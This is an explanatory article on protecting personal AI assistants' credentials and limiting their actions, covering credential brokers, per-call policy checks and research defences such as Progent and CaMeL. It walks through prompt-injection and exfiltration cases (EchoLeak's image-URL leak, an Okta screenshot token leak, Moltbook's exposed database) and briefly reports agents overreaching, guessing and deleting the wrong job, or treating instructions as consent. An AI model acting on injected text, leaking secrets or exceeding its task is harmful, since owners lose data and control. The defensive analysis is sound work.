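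| Place | How the secret gets there | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | The harness saves keys as plain text in settings the assistant can read | Use the system's keychain or a password manager |
| Environment variable | The system passes the value to a program, and usually on to every command it starts | Give it only to the program that needs it |
| The model's context | The owner types a password into the chat, or a tool returns one | Keep secrets out of chats and tool results |
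| Log | A program records a full web address or request that contains a token | Keep tokens out of web addresses, and mask them in logs |
| Screenshot | The assistant photographs a window where a token is visible | Don't let it record the screen |
| Backup | A copy of the assistant's folder includes its keys | Leave credentials out, or encrypt the copy |

Kirk and Daly found that when OAuth isn't available, OpenClaw can store secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent itself can read. In one test, the agent needed access to an X account and asked for the login in a Telegram chat, which wasn't end-to-end encrypted. A password typed there reaches Telegram and the model's provider, and it may stay in the conversation history after the task is finished.

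Assistants can make more copies of a credential during ordinary work. Microsoft describes an agent that came across a customer's credential during an investigation, quoted it in its report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The company then had two more copies in places that nobody checks when replacing old passwords. Deleting every copy is difficult, so after a leak the owner should replace the credential itself.

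The largest exposure was at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder has said that AI wrote all of its code. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found a database key in code that the site sends to every browser. Such a key can be harmless if the database has rules about who may see which records, but Moltbook's had none. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could read the access tokens of 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages.

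The tokens let an attacker impersonate any agent on Moltbook, which is of limited value. The private messages were potentially worse because some contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text. Whoever shared those keys presumably trusted the messages to stay private, so a mistake at a young website exposed accounts at unrelated companies. Visitors could also change posts that other agents would read, even after the first repair. Moltbook's team fixed the last known vulnerability a little over three hours after Wiz contacted them. Fortune (2026) reported the findings, and another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the faulty database independently. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone copied the data before the fix. The 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 owners, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how many people were affected.

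In Okta's best-known demonstration, OpenClaw, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked a refresh token in a screenshot. Kirk and Daly assumed that the owner had given the agent full access to a computer, including its keychain of saved passwords, and controlled it through Telegram. They also assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's Telegram account. The attacker got the agent to display the token on the computer's own screen, on the grounds that showing it in the chat would be unsafe. A restart then cleared the agent's memory of this. When asked for a screenshot of the desktop, the agent sent one to the chat with the token visible.

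Kirk and Daly also tested other models, including dolphin-mistral:7b, whose makers had removed the usual restrictions. An agent running on it was told only to fill in a form on a mock website, and it put all its stored credentials into the email field, with no attacker involved. An agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a Wi-Fi password and passed it on, because the user had earlier set the keychain to always allow access. In another test, an agent handed over a Gmail refresh token and then warned that the token was no longer safe. Claude models often noticed suspicious requests, and in one exchange the agent refused to provide code that would have exposed its credentials.

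These are single demonstrations without success rates, so they can't show how often such leaks would happen, and Okta benefits commercially if companies worry about them. The screenshot test also starts from a severe compromise, since an attacker who controls the Telegram account can already tell the agent to read the owner's mail. The attacker also gains a token that may still work after the owner recovers the account. The tests do show that a model may withhold a secret in one form and disclose it in another, which is a good reason to keep the secret where the model can't access it.

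### The login that controls the assistant

Owners tend to think about the tokens their assistant holds and forget the one that lets them give it orders. In September 2026 the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed how malicious software could steal that token through a flaw in the Mac app for Meta's Muse. Meta had released the app on 17 September, nine days after Muse itself.

Muse sends spoken commands to Meta's servers for transcription. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that an undocumented setting in the app determined where the commands went. Without special permission from macOS, any program running under the user's account could change this setting and capture the token that controls the assistant. Wardle used a hijacked session to find the location of a linked iPhone. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse already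 has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue*, the attack required the user to dictate a command, and access to private information depended on which apps the user had connected. Wardle pointed out that an attacker could use the assistant to steal data from a Mac, without writing elaborate software.

Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting from the public version, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. David Singleton of Meta said the flaw was not a remote exploit but a local privilege escalation, which gives more power to someone who already has some access to the computer. That is accurate, but Wardle answered that a remote attacker could get that access by tricking the user into pasting a command. Singleton's description also leaves out how much more an attacker with limited access can do through an assistant. Without Muse, a malicious program on a Mac has to get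 past the system's separate permissions for location, messages and files, but the assistant may already have those permissions.

Meta had protected the users' other credentials well by keeping them in the cloud, outside the part of the system where the model works. Wardle's attack didn't defeat that protection, but a thief who can command the assistant doesn't need the mail token. The chat account or app that controls an assistant should therefore require a strong second proof of identity, at least as good as the one on the mailbox.

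### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a separate program that holds secrets and uses them for the assistant, which never sees them. In the plumber errand, reading a message through a broker takes five steps:

1. The assistant asks to read a particular message. The request contains no password or token.
2. The broker checks which assistant is asking and whether its list of permitted actions includes reading mail.
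3. The broker takes the access token from its own store, first using the refresh token if the old one has expired.
4. It adds the token to the request and forwards it to the mail service.
5. It removes anything secret from the technical part of the reply, records the request, and passes the message to the assistant.

The token never enters the model's context, so the assistant can't paste it into a form, save it to memory or show it in a screenshot. A stolen backup of the assistant's folder doesn't contain it either. Every adds that an attacker who takes over the agent must keep working through the broker. The attacker can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere, and any misuse is limited to permitted requests, appears in the log and ends with the session.

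In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, describes a simple broker that adds a secret to whatever web request the assistant has composed. If a manipulated assistant can choose the address, it can make the broker send the secret to an attacker's server. McKerchar therefore recommends sealed tools for the most sensitive connections. With a sealed tool, the assistant picks an action from a fixed list and fills in a few details, such as a message number. The broker then composes the request and sends it only to the address set for that tool.

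A sealed tool can also be narrower than the service's own scopes. For example, the broker might hold a gmail.compose token, which permits sending mail, but offer the assistant only "save draft". Google has no separate scope for saving drafts, so the token in the broker's store can still send mail. This approach is less flexible, because somebody has to define each tool in advance and the assistant can't try out a feature that nobody has listed.

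A broker doesn't check whether a permitted request is a good idea. If it offers "send message" and a stranger's email tricks the assistant into forwarding a tax return, the broker confirms that sending is permitted and adds the token, becoming a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. Preventing this requires rules about individual tool calls, such as a fixed list of recipients. A broker also doesn't hide secrets that arrive as ordinary content. When it delivers an email to the assistant, it delivers any password-reset link the email contains.

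NVIDIA argues that a narrow credential limits the possible harm, but that keeping the credential out of the agent's reach is a stronger boundary. For a mailbox, hiding a token with full rights prevents its theft, but an assistant under a stranger's influence can still use every right the broker passes on. A narrower token limits the harm from both theft and this misuse, so an owner who can take only one of these measures would usually do better to narrow the token.

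The broker also needs protection. If it runs under the same computer account as the assistant, the assistant may be able to open the broker's credential store. Muse has a broker called Sentinel, which, according to Columbus, adds the real token as a request leaves the system. The tokens are in a separate store, but on the same virtual machine as the agent. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that the security firm NebuSec showed how a malicious web page could start a chain of attacks that ended with control of that machine and access to the stored credentials. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published them, and TechRadar mentions no evidence of real attacks. If the broker had been on a different machine, an attacker would have had one more barrier to get past.

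Revoking a credential at the broker doesn't necessarily end all access. OpenAI's guide warns that old tokens can remain valid after the broker stops issuing new ones, until they expire or someone revokes them at the service. Stopping the assistant's current task requires a separate step.

People who run their own assistants have fewer options than companies. Agent Vault, a free program from Infisical, adds secrets to an agent's outgoing requests. TRM Labs wanted it for its internal agents but first had to write code to connect it to its own secrets store. McKerchar found no single project that fully provides sealed tools. A password manager is a clear improvement on a configuration file, but if the assistant looks up the password and types it in, the password passes through the model's context, so the manager isn't a broker. Most people will get a broker only as part of a product like Muse,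 and they can't easily check how well the broker works.

Owners should also keep a short written list of the credentials they have given an assistant by hand, recording where each one is used but not the credential itself. Columbus notes that giving Muse an API key creates no OAuth connection, so company software that monitors only those connections will miss it. Similarly, the list of connected apps in a Google account won't show a key or password that the owner typed into an assistant.

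### Standards for agent identity

Standards bodies are still working out how a service should recognise an agent and the person behind it. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposes a project to show how existing identity standards, including OAuth, could work for agents. NIST invited public comments until 2 April on a list of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, and how to tie an agent's actions to a human's approval.

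The project aims to produce a practical guide with working examples. It would start with companies, which have more control over their agents and systems, and might cover individuals' agents later. However, one of its examples, managing calendars for staff, is close to what a personal assistant does.

NIST has continued its related work. By August, OpenAI's guide cited NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and a summary of public responses on agent security. The summary, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, covers responses to a different request for comments, so it isn't the outcome of the identity paper.

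*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. According to Surapani and colleagues, the draft treats an agent as a running program with its own identity that acts on authority borrowed from a user. The agent's requests should include information about both the user and the system, so that a service can decide whether to allow an action and an investigator can later trace it. In August, OpenAI called the document an individual draft in progress, meaning that its authors submitted it themselves and it is not an IETF standard.

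Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, already lets an app request permission for a specific transaction, such as a payment of a stated amount. Surapani and colleagues consider it useful but incomplete, because services lack a widely shared vocabulary for describing a task's purpose or the limits a person has approved. A mail service would need such a vocabulary before it could issue a token that lets an assistant read one plumber's messages until Thursday and do nothing else.

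## Limiting each action and where data may go

An owner who wants a limit as narrow as "one plumber's messages until Thursday" has to enforce it in the harness or credential broker that carries the assistant's requests to the mail service. Ordinary software there can inspect each request. It can allow a confirmation of Thursday's visit and block an email sending last year's tax return to a stranger, even though the gmail.send scope permits both.

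### Five levels of access

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a designer can narrow an assistant's access. The right-hand column applies them to the plumber errand.

| Level | What the limit decides | In the plumber errand |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | Mail, calendar and drafts, but no tool for deleting |
| Invocation | Whether this step needs the tool | No sending while the assistant is still searching |
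| Argument | Which details the call may contain | A reply only to the plumber's address |
| Data | How much the tool returns | Busy times without the titles of appointments |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent (a helper the assistant starts for part of a task) inherits | A helper that looks up a date can't send mail |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examines three common packages for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none of them checks the details of each call before running it. An agent given a payment tool to settle one invoice can therefore use it to pay somebody else, unless the developer adds a check.

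Developers could also limit much more tightly which tools the model sees. An assistant that is summarising an email has no use for tools that send, forward or delete. If those tools are available anyway, only the model's refusal can stop a malicious instruction in the email from triggering them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes hiding risky tools until the task needs them and someone has authorised their use. The developer writes a record for each tool, stating what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and which facts must hold before the model may see it. For instance, the tool for sending email stays hidden until the system has recorded that the recipient is confirmed. That confirmation must come from a trusted step, such as a click by the user or a check of verified message data, and not from text copied out of an email.

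Their method also prefers safer routes to the same goal. It gives each possible route a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator sets λ, the weight given to risk, higher for a more cautious assistant. The route with the lower score is preferred. With λ at 0, a single irreversible step scores 1 and beats a safe route of six steps, which scores 6. With λ at 2, the default, the irreversible step scores 9 and loses to the safe route.

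On Iyer and Babu's benchmark, this method stopped planted instructions from triggering any hidden high-risk tool, and the agents still completed tasks that properly required one. Seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026. The protection failed when the researchers let injected text forge the authorisation. The method also doesn't check how the model uses a tool once it is visible, so an assistant that may send one confirmation can still send it to the wrong person.

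### A policy check for the mailbox assistant

The narrow mailbox assistant can send drafts only to its owner. Suppose the owner gets tired of copying out confirmations and decides to let it send routine ones from its own address. The broker could run this check on every call:

```
if the tool is read_forwarded_mail or read_busy_times: allow
if the tool is add_event and the event has no guests:  allow
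if the tool is save_draft:                            allow
if the tool is send_mail:
    if any attachment is outside the folder "May send":  refuse
    if every recipient (to, cc, bcc) is a known contact: allow
    otherwise:                                           ask the owner
for anything else:                                    refuse
```

A confirmation to the plumber goes out at once because he is in the contacts. If a malicious email gets the assistant to attach a tax return to a message to a stranger, the broker refuses to send it because the file is outside the permitted folder. If the assistant pastes the figures into the message instead, the attachment rule allows the call, but the owner decides whether to send it because the recipient is unknown. The last line blocks any attempt to set up forwarding. These rules apply whether or not the model notices the attack.

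The check works only if the assistant cannot edit the list of contacts. Otherwise, an attacker could have it add an address and then send the message there. The broker must also check each file's actual location, because a shortcut in the permitted folder may lead to a document elsewhere. Many mail services have a separate command for sending a saved draft. The last line blocks that command, but an owner who later allows it must apply the same tests to the draft as it is when sent.

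The larger weakness is that the check covers only the address, not the meaning of the message. It would let the assistant accept the plumber's quote for a new boiler, or send him the school's letters if he, or someone who had broken into his account, asked for them in a hidden instruction. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an email passes every test of its form but its body contains a customer's data from another task. They conclude that a check should also take into account what the agent read before it tried to act. One of their principles is that an agent that has read untrusted content should need fresh authorisation before it writes or sends anything. A mailbox assistant reads strangers' text all day, so it would need authorisation for almost every message it sends. An owner could apply the principle to unusual messages and accept the remaining risk for a short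 list of contacts.

Surapani and colleagues observe that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the service is hard to bypass but often receives only a valid token. A broker is a reasonable compromise if the assistant has no other way to reach the mail service.

### Progent: rules for each task

Fixed rules suit an assistant with one job, but a general assistant needs different rules for every request, and writing them by hand each time would be tedious. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) has a language model write the rules and a conventional program enforce them. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the call's arguments. The system sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any call that no rule allows.

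In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. The rules change as the agent works:

1. From the request alone, the policy model writes a rule that allows a search for that one email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes adding the tools this requires. Since the proposal gives the agent more power, it needs approval.
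3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy model now limits posting to that name, which Progent applies without asking.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt and tells the agent to carry on with the task.

At the fourth step, the policy model might follow the instruction and propose a rule that allows the forwarding. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare every proposal with the existing rules. It applies a new policy automatically only if that policy allows no call that the old one blocked. Any other proposal goes to an approver, which can be a person or a preset rule.

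*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent in March because hostile text in a tool's results could loosen the rules. The May 2026 version guarantees that the rules can't loosen without approval, but the approver could still make the wrong decision. In the example, adding tools because Alice's email asks for them is correct, but an attacker who had taken over Alice's account could make the same request.

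Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work with hostile instructions planted in the data. With GPT-4o as both agent and policy model, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

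The approver in these tests accepted every proposal, to imitate a careless user. This in effect switched off the formal guarantee, so the figures measure only how well the policy model resisted deception. The initial rules, written from the request alone before the agent had read anything untrusted, were enough to reduce the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. When a security-minded person reviewed these rules and each proposed expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval, which suggests this review is practical, at least for tasks like these.

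Shi and colleagues left out two of AgentDojo's attacks, which steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop that kind of manipulation, because the user did ask the agent to book a hotel.

### MiniScope: permissions derived from the tools

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) limits an assistant's permissions without relying on a model's judgement about what is safe. It starts from the permissions that services already define and works out which ones include others. Gmail's permission to modify mail, for instance, includes permission to read it. Given the tool calls a task requires, MiniScope finds the least permissive set of permissions that covers them, using integer programming, a standard method for choosing the best combination from a list. It then asks the user for these permissions, much as a phone asks before an app may use the camera.

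Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial tasks based on ten popular applications. It added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time and granted fewer permissions than a method in which a language model chose them. These tests measured running time and excess permissions, so their results can't be compared with Progent's attack figures. MiniScope can't request anything narrower than the scopes a service offers.

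There may be more than one "smallest set of permissions." *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's account doesn't discuss whether its best solution is the only one. In Gmail, for example, an assistant can list the owner's labels with permission to see and edit labels, or with permission to see labels and message headers, which include the names of everyone who writes to the owner. Neither set of permissions includes the other, so a program needs some ranking of harms to choose between them, and people would reasonably rank those harms differently.

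### AgentSandbox: a temporary agent with little data

AgentSandbox, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, adds to the earlier limits on an assistant's actions by also restricting the information available to it. It divides the work between a persistent agent, which keeps the user's profile and preferences, and a temporary agent, which exists for only one task. Only the temporary agent interacts with outside services.

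Before the temporary agent starts, a component called the data minimiser selects the personal information the agent needs. A firewall checks everything that passes between the temporary agent and the outside world, and a filter inspects its answer before the persistent agent uses it. In the plumber errand, the temporary agent might receive the plumber's two messages and three free times on Thursday. A hidden instruction in one of the messages could not make the agent steal other mail, because the agent would have none. The instruction would also have no effect on next week's errand, because the agent that read it would no longer exist.

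Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a trip to Paris, in which a compromised flight-search tool returns a note instructing the agent to authorise a $500 payment to an attacker. A temporary agent that only compares flights doesn't need the card number, but the one that later buys the ticket does, so the firewall's fixed rules must provide the protection at that step.

The least certain part of the design is the data minimiser, which learns from earlier tasks how to balance privacy against usefulness. Withholding too much makes the assistant fail or ask the user, while releasing too much gives the temporary agent data it could leak. Zhang and colleagues call AgentSandbox a conceptual framework. They report that in their tests it stayed highly useful with and without attacks, and substantially reduced the privacy risks.

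*ToolMinimize* (2026) applies the same idea to individual tool calls, rewriting them to remove personal details that the tool doesn't need. For example, a restaurant needs to know that a guest can't eat nuts, but it doesn't need the doctor's letter that says so. The evaluation covers 90 scenarios, but it imitates the behaviour of four language models with fixed formulas instead of running the models. It therefore tests whether the software removes what it should, but doesn't measure how much live assistants overshare.

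### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), prevents strangers' text from determining which actions the assistant takes. A model that sees only the user's request writes the whole plan as a short program. For the plumber errand, the program would find the plumber's latest message, extract the date and time, add an event and save a reply to the same sender. An interpreter then runs the program. To extract the date and time, it passes the email's text to a second model that has no tools and can only return an answer.

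A hidden instruction in the plumber's email can therefore make the date wrong, but it can't add a step to the program that forwards the inbox, because the model that wrote the program never reads the email.

A wrong value can still do damage, for instance if it is used as the address for a message. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and these labels follow the data through the program. If the assistant combines a hospital letter and a newsletter in one summary, the summary stays as confidential as the letter and as untrustworthy as the newsletter. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, and it can refuse to send the summary to the newsletter's publisher. A related system, FIDES, also uses labels to track confidentiality and trustworthiness.

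According to Debenedetti and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, against 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. Much of that difference arises because an assistant can't plan everything in advance if the steps depend on what it reads. This is true of the errand in Alice's email, since the request doesn't mention Slack. Shi and colleagues also object that CaMeL requires rebuilding the agent, whereas a developer can add Progent to an existing one.

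Labels don't require a complete plan. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, in which the developer labels each agent, tool and database in advance, and the system records how information moves among them. A rule can then block a path, such as one from a public web page to a door lock, or have the system ask the user about it. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, InjecAgent, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed as many tasks as unprotected ones. But Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its task only when an outsider manipulates it. Neither assumption would have held for the overreach that employees reported in Meta's tests.

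| Design | Who or what sets the limit | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model writes rules, and fixed software enforces them | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | About the same |
| Progent | As above | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% before, 3.9% after | About the same |
| MiniScope | Software calculates the smallest set of permissions | Artificial tasks based on ten applications | Measures permissions instead | Measures running time instead, up 1–6% |
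| AgentSandbox | A learned component selects the data | Attacked and ordinary tasks | Substantial reduction reported | High usefulness reported |
| CaMeL | A plan from the user's request, and labels on data | AgentDojo | Provable security claimed | 77%, against 84% without it |

The rows can't be used to rank the designs, because the tests, models and definitions of success differ. The models' age is another problem. Shi and colleagues also tried Progent with models other than GPT-4o, but even in the revised paper these all date from 2024 and 2025. Some were much more resistant to attack than GPT-4o even without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8 per cent of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5 per cent with it. Newer models may leave fewer attacks for such a system to prevent, or may face more sophisticated attacks than those in AgentDojo, so how far these figures apply to the models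 of 2026 has yet to be shown.

### Egress control and EchoLeak

Each of these designs can leave some way for data to get out, so security engineers add egress control, which limits the outside destinations a machine or program may send data to. They usually do this with a list of permitted internet addresses. If the assistant's computer can reach only the calendar, the mail service and the model's provider, a hijacked assistant can't upload the owner's files to an attacker's website. This removes the third element of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out, as long as none of the permitted destinations passes data on.

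EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security published in June 2025, showed how much depends on that condition. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, chats and shared documents. The attack put at risk anything Copilot could retrieve for the victim, which could include messages, files in OneDrive and SharePoint, and Teams conversations.

The attacker sent the employee an email containing hidden instructions. These were worded like advice to a human recipient, so Microsoft's filter for malicious text did not block them. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. Following the instructions, it included an image in its answer and put confidential details in the image's web address. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the details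 to the attacker without anyone clicking on anything.

Copilot was designed to remove links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The page also allowed images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft service that fetches web content for users. The attack used this service to pass the request on to the attacker's server, so the browser itself contacted only approved addresses. Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers.

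A check on tool calls would probably not have prevented the theft, because the data left through the text of an answer. Shi and colleagues state that Progent doesn't cover attacks on text output. Designers therefore need to limit what an assistant's answers can load as well as what its tools can do. The simplest measure is to show any answer that draws on strangers' messages as plain text, with no loaded images or clickable links. A system that labels data could instead keep confidential data out of all web addresses.

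The attack on Claude Cowork exploited the same weakness, using hidden instructions to have files uploaded through an address that Cowork is allowed to contact. A list that approves a whole service approves every account on it, including the attacker's. Where the software permits, the owner or developer should approve only a particular account or kind of request. A list of network addresses isn't enough for the mailbox assistant, because messages to the plumber and to a thief leave through the same mail server. The broker has to distinguish them using its recipient rule.

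### Who writes the rules

The mailbox check took eight lines because the assistant has few tools and one job. It is harder to write rules for a request like "Sort out my inbox", for which a model could reasonably allow the assistant to read, move, answer and delete everything. Shi and colleagues concede that an ambiguous request can lead Progent to allow more than the task needs. Using the rest of the conversation to interpret the request is unsafe once that conversation includes text from strangers.

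Skills can easily give an assistant more power than a request justifies. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 skills and found that 6,590, nearly 10 per cent, took actions that some ordinary request didn't call for. One skill for tracking periods of concentrated work could chart the past week, as described, but it also included instructions to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the computer and the commands its owner had typed. A list of forbidden actions doesn't solve the problem, because the same action can be proper for one request and excessive for another. Wu and colleagues call an action excessive if the request doesn't authorise it, or if the task still succeeds when they remove it. The removal test is similar to asking which part of a task would fail without a given right, but software can run it thousands of times.

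Rules that are too strict also block legitimate requests. The plumber may write from his wife's address, or a school may need a form from a folder that the owner forgot to approve. Ji and colleagues found that IsolateGPT, an earlier design that keeps applications apart, completed up to 34 per cent fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of tasks that needed several tools. People who face such obstacles every day will switch the protection off. Surapani and colleagues therefore want researchers to report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users alongside the number of attacks stopped.

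Most of the replies from 2026 combine a fixed outer limit with a flexible inner one. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on coding assistants, a model predicts what a task will need before seeing any of the project's files. Ordinary software checks the prediction and turns it into the outer limit for the whole task. The assistant can give a sub-agent part of that authority but can't exceed the limit, whatever the files contain. The limit still depends on the accuracy of the prediction, and the work stops if the limit is too low.

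Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* bases a company agent's permissions on three sources. The agent's role sets the maximum, a classifier selects what the current task needs, and company policy forbids certain combinations of permissions. A household could forbid combinations too. For example, the owner might let an assistant read the bank's letters and send mail, but not do both in the same task.

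Such combinations can also arise between agents. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses what agents can do together. If one assistant can save bank statements in a shared folder and another can read the folder and send mail, a statement can reach a stranger without either assistant exceeding its rights. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence which others, then treating each agent as if it also had the rights of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents. The theory hasn't been tested in an experiment, and it deliberately overstates the danger by counting every possible path, whether or not anything would travel along it.

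Progent also lets users, developers and companies write permanent rules that take priority over anything the policy model produces. For a personal assistant, the best arrangement seems to be for the owner to write the few prohibitions that matter most, such as no sending to strangers and no access to reset links, and for a model to narrow the rules further for each errand. The owner's prohibitions still hold if the model infers too much from a vague request.

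### Assistants that click through screens

These controls assume that a tool call identifies the action being requested. A call to send a message, for example, includes the message and the address, and a check can test both. An assistant that operates a computer by looking at the screen instead requests a click at a certain point, which might archive a message, send it or make a purchase, depending on what is on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it pointless to write security rules for clicks and keystrokes. They note that CaMeL and FIDES need tools with meaningful names and inputs, and Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't yet handle agents that work through graphical interfaces.

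Shi and colleagues suggest confining such an agent to one region of the screen, for example the window of a permitted application. That would keep it out of the banking app, but it wouldn't allow "save draft" while blocking "send" when the buttons are next to each other.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that applies its rules to the requests a browser sends to websites. Whatever an assistant clicks, the browser has to send a request to change anything on the site, and that request shows whether the site is about to post a comment or delete an account. ceLLMate relies on information from the website's developers about what each request does, so it depends on the sites' cooperation. Predicting the right rules from a user's words is also still a research problem. Desktop programs need a different solution because many of them don't communicate through a browser.

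An owner who has the choice should therefore connect a mailbox through defined tools and keep the assistant's browser signed out of it. Screen control is less worrying for tasks that need no login, such as comparing boiler prices.

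## Approving, reviewing and withdrawing access

The broker's rules settle most of the mailbox assistant's requests, but the owner has to decide whether it can email someone outside the contacts list. A few such decisions a week are manageable. If the assistant asks for approval for everything, the owner will soon start approving requests without reading them, and may let a harmful one through.

### Which actions should wait for a person

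Five kinds of action usually deserve a person's attention: sending data out, spending money, deleting things, changing account settings and making commitments. Each can do harm the owner can't easily reverse. OpenAI similarly recommends that companies require an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers.

For some of these actions, it is simpler to deny the assistant permission altogether than to have it request approval.

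| Kind of action | Example for the mailbox assistant | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | A reply to an unknown address, or an event with guests | The owner, each time |
| Spending money | A deposit for the plumber | The owner, each time, with a limit on the card |
| Deleting | Clearing out old newsletters | The owner, who deletes from a list the assistant suggests |
| Changing account settings | A forwarding rule, or more rights for the assistant | The owner alone; the broker refuses the assistant |
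| Making a commitment | Accepting a quote for a new boiler | The owner, each time |

Commitments are the hardest to detect, because the broker's check would let the assistant accept the boiler quote without approval if the message went to a known contact. The broker could automatically send only a fixed sentence with blanks for the date and time, and hold anything in the assistant's own words for approval. The confirmations would sound stiff, but the broker wouldn't have to interpret their meaning. Alternatively, a second model could look for messages that seem to promise something. OpenAI considers such advisory checks useful for ambiguous cases, but warns against relying on them alone to prevent something that must not happen automatically.

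Asking for approval too often can also defeat the purpose of using an assistant. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, describes how Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe had an agent arrange for a cleaner to collect his clothes. The agent settled the details by email, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and told him when it was done. If he had needed to approve every email, calling the cleaner himself might have been just as easy. But Greenstein wasn't sure he would let an agent answer customer feedback while he slept.

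A check just before the final step can also catch earlier mistakes. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95 per cent accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the errors were independent, it would get all 20 steps right about 36 per cent of the time. An owner who checks the date and recipient before a confirmation goes out may catch an error from any earlier step, if the approval request includes those details.

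### What an approval request must show

An approval request has to show the effect of the action, the item it affects and the recipient. OpenAI warns against giving reviewers only the name of a familiar service, such as "Gmail", because they can't judge an email from that alone.

| Detail | Poor request | Useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | "Use Gmail?" | Send an email; you can't take it back |
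| Item | Missing | The full text, and one attachment, "boiler-photo.jpg" |
| Recipient | Missing | An address that is not in your contacts |

The broker should build this request from the tool call itself, not from the assistant's description of it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing most permission prompts with a second model that judges each action. Anthropic withholds the assistant's explanations from that model because the assistant might talk it into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. A plausible explanation can mislead a person in the same way. If the request includes the assistant's reasons, they should be clearly separated from the facts.

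An approval request has to name the exact item because assistants sometimes guess. In one case based on Anthropic's internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval request with the job's full name and owner, rather than just "cancel your job", would have given the user a chance to notice the guess.

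Approval for one action shouldn't carry over to another. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its checker had missed and found that in most cases the checker had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it treated an instruction to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A broker can avoid this by tying each approval to one exact message and requesting approval again if the text, attachments or recipient change. It should also treat silence as a refusal.

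People can't judge a request they don't understand, even if it is complete. Anthropic expects programmers to be able to judge the commands Claude Code proposes, but doesn't expect this of office workers using Claude Cowork. It recommends fixed limits with no exceptions wherever an approval would require expertise the typical user lacks. For example, a mailbox owner can judge a draft email to a plumber, but may not be able to judge a request to change the mail server's authentication settings.

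### The evidence on approval fatigue

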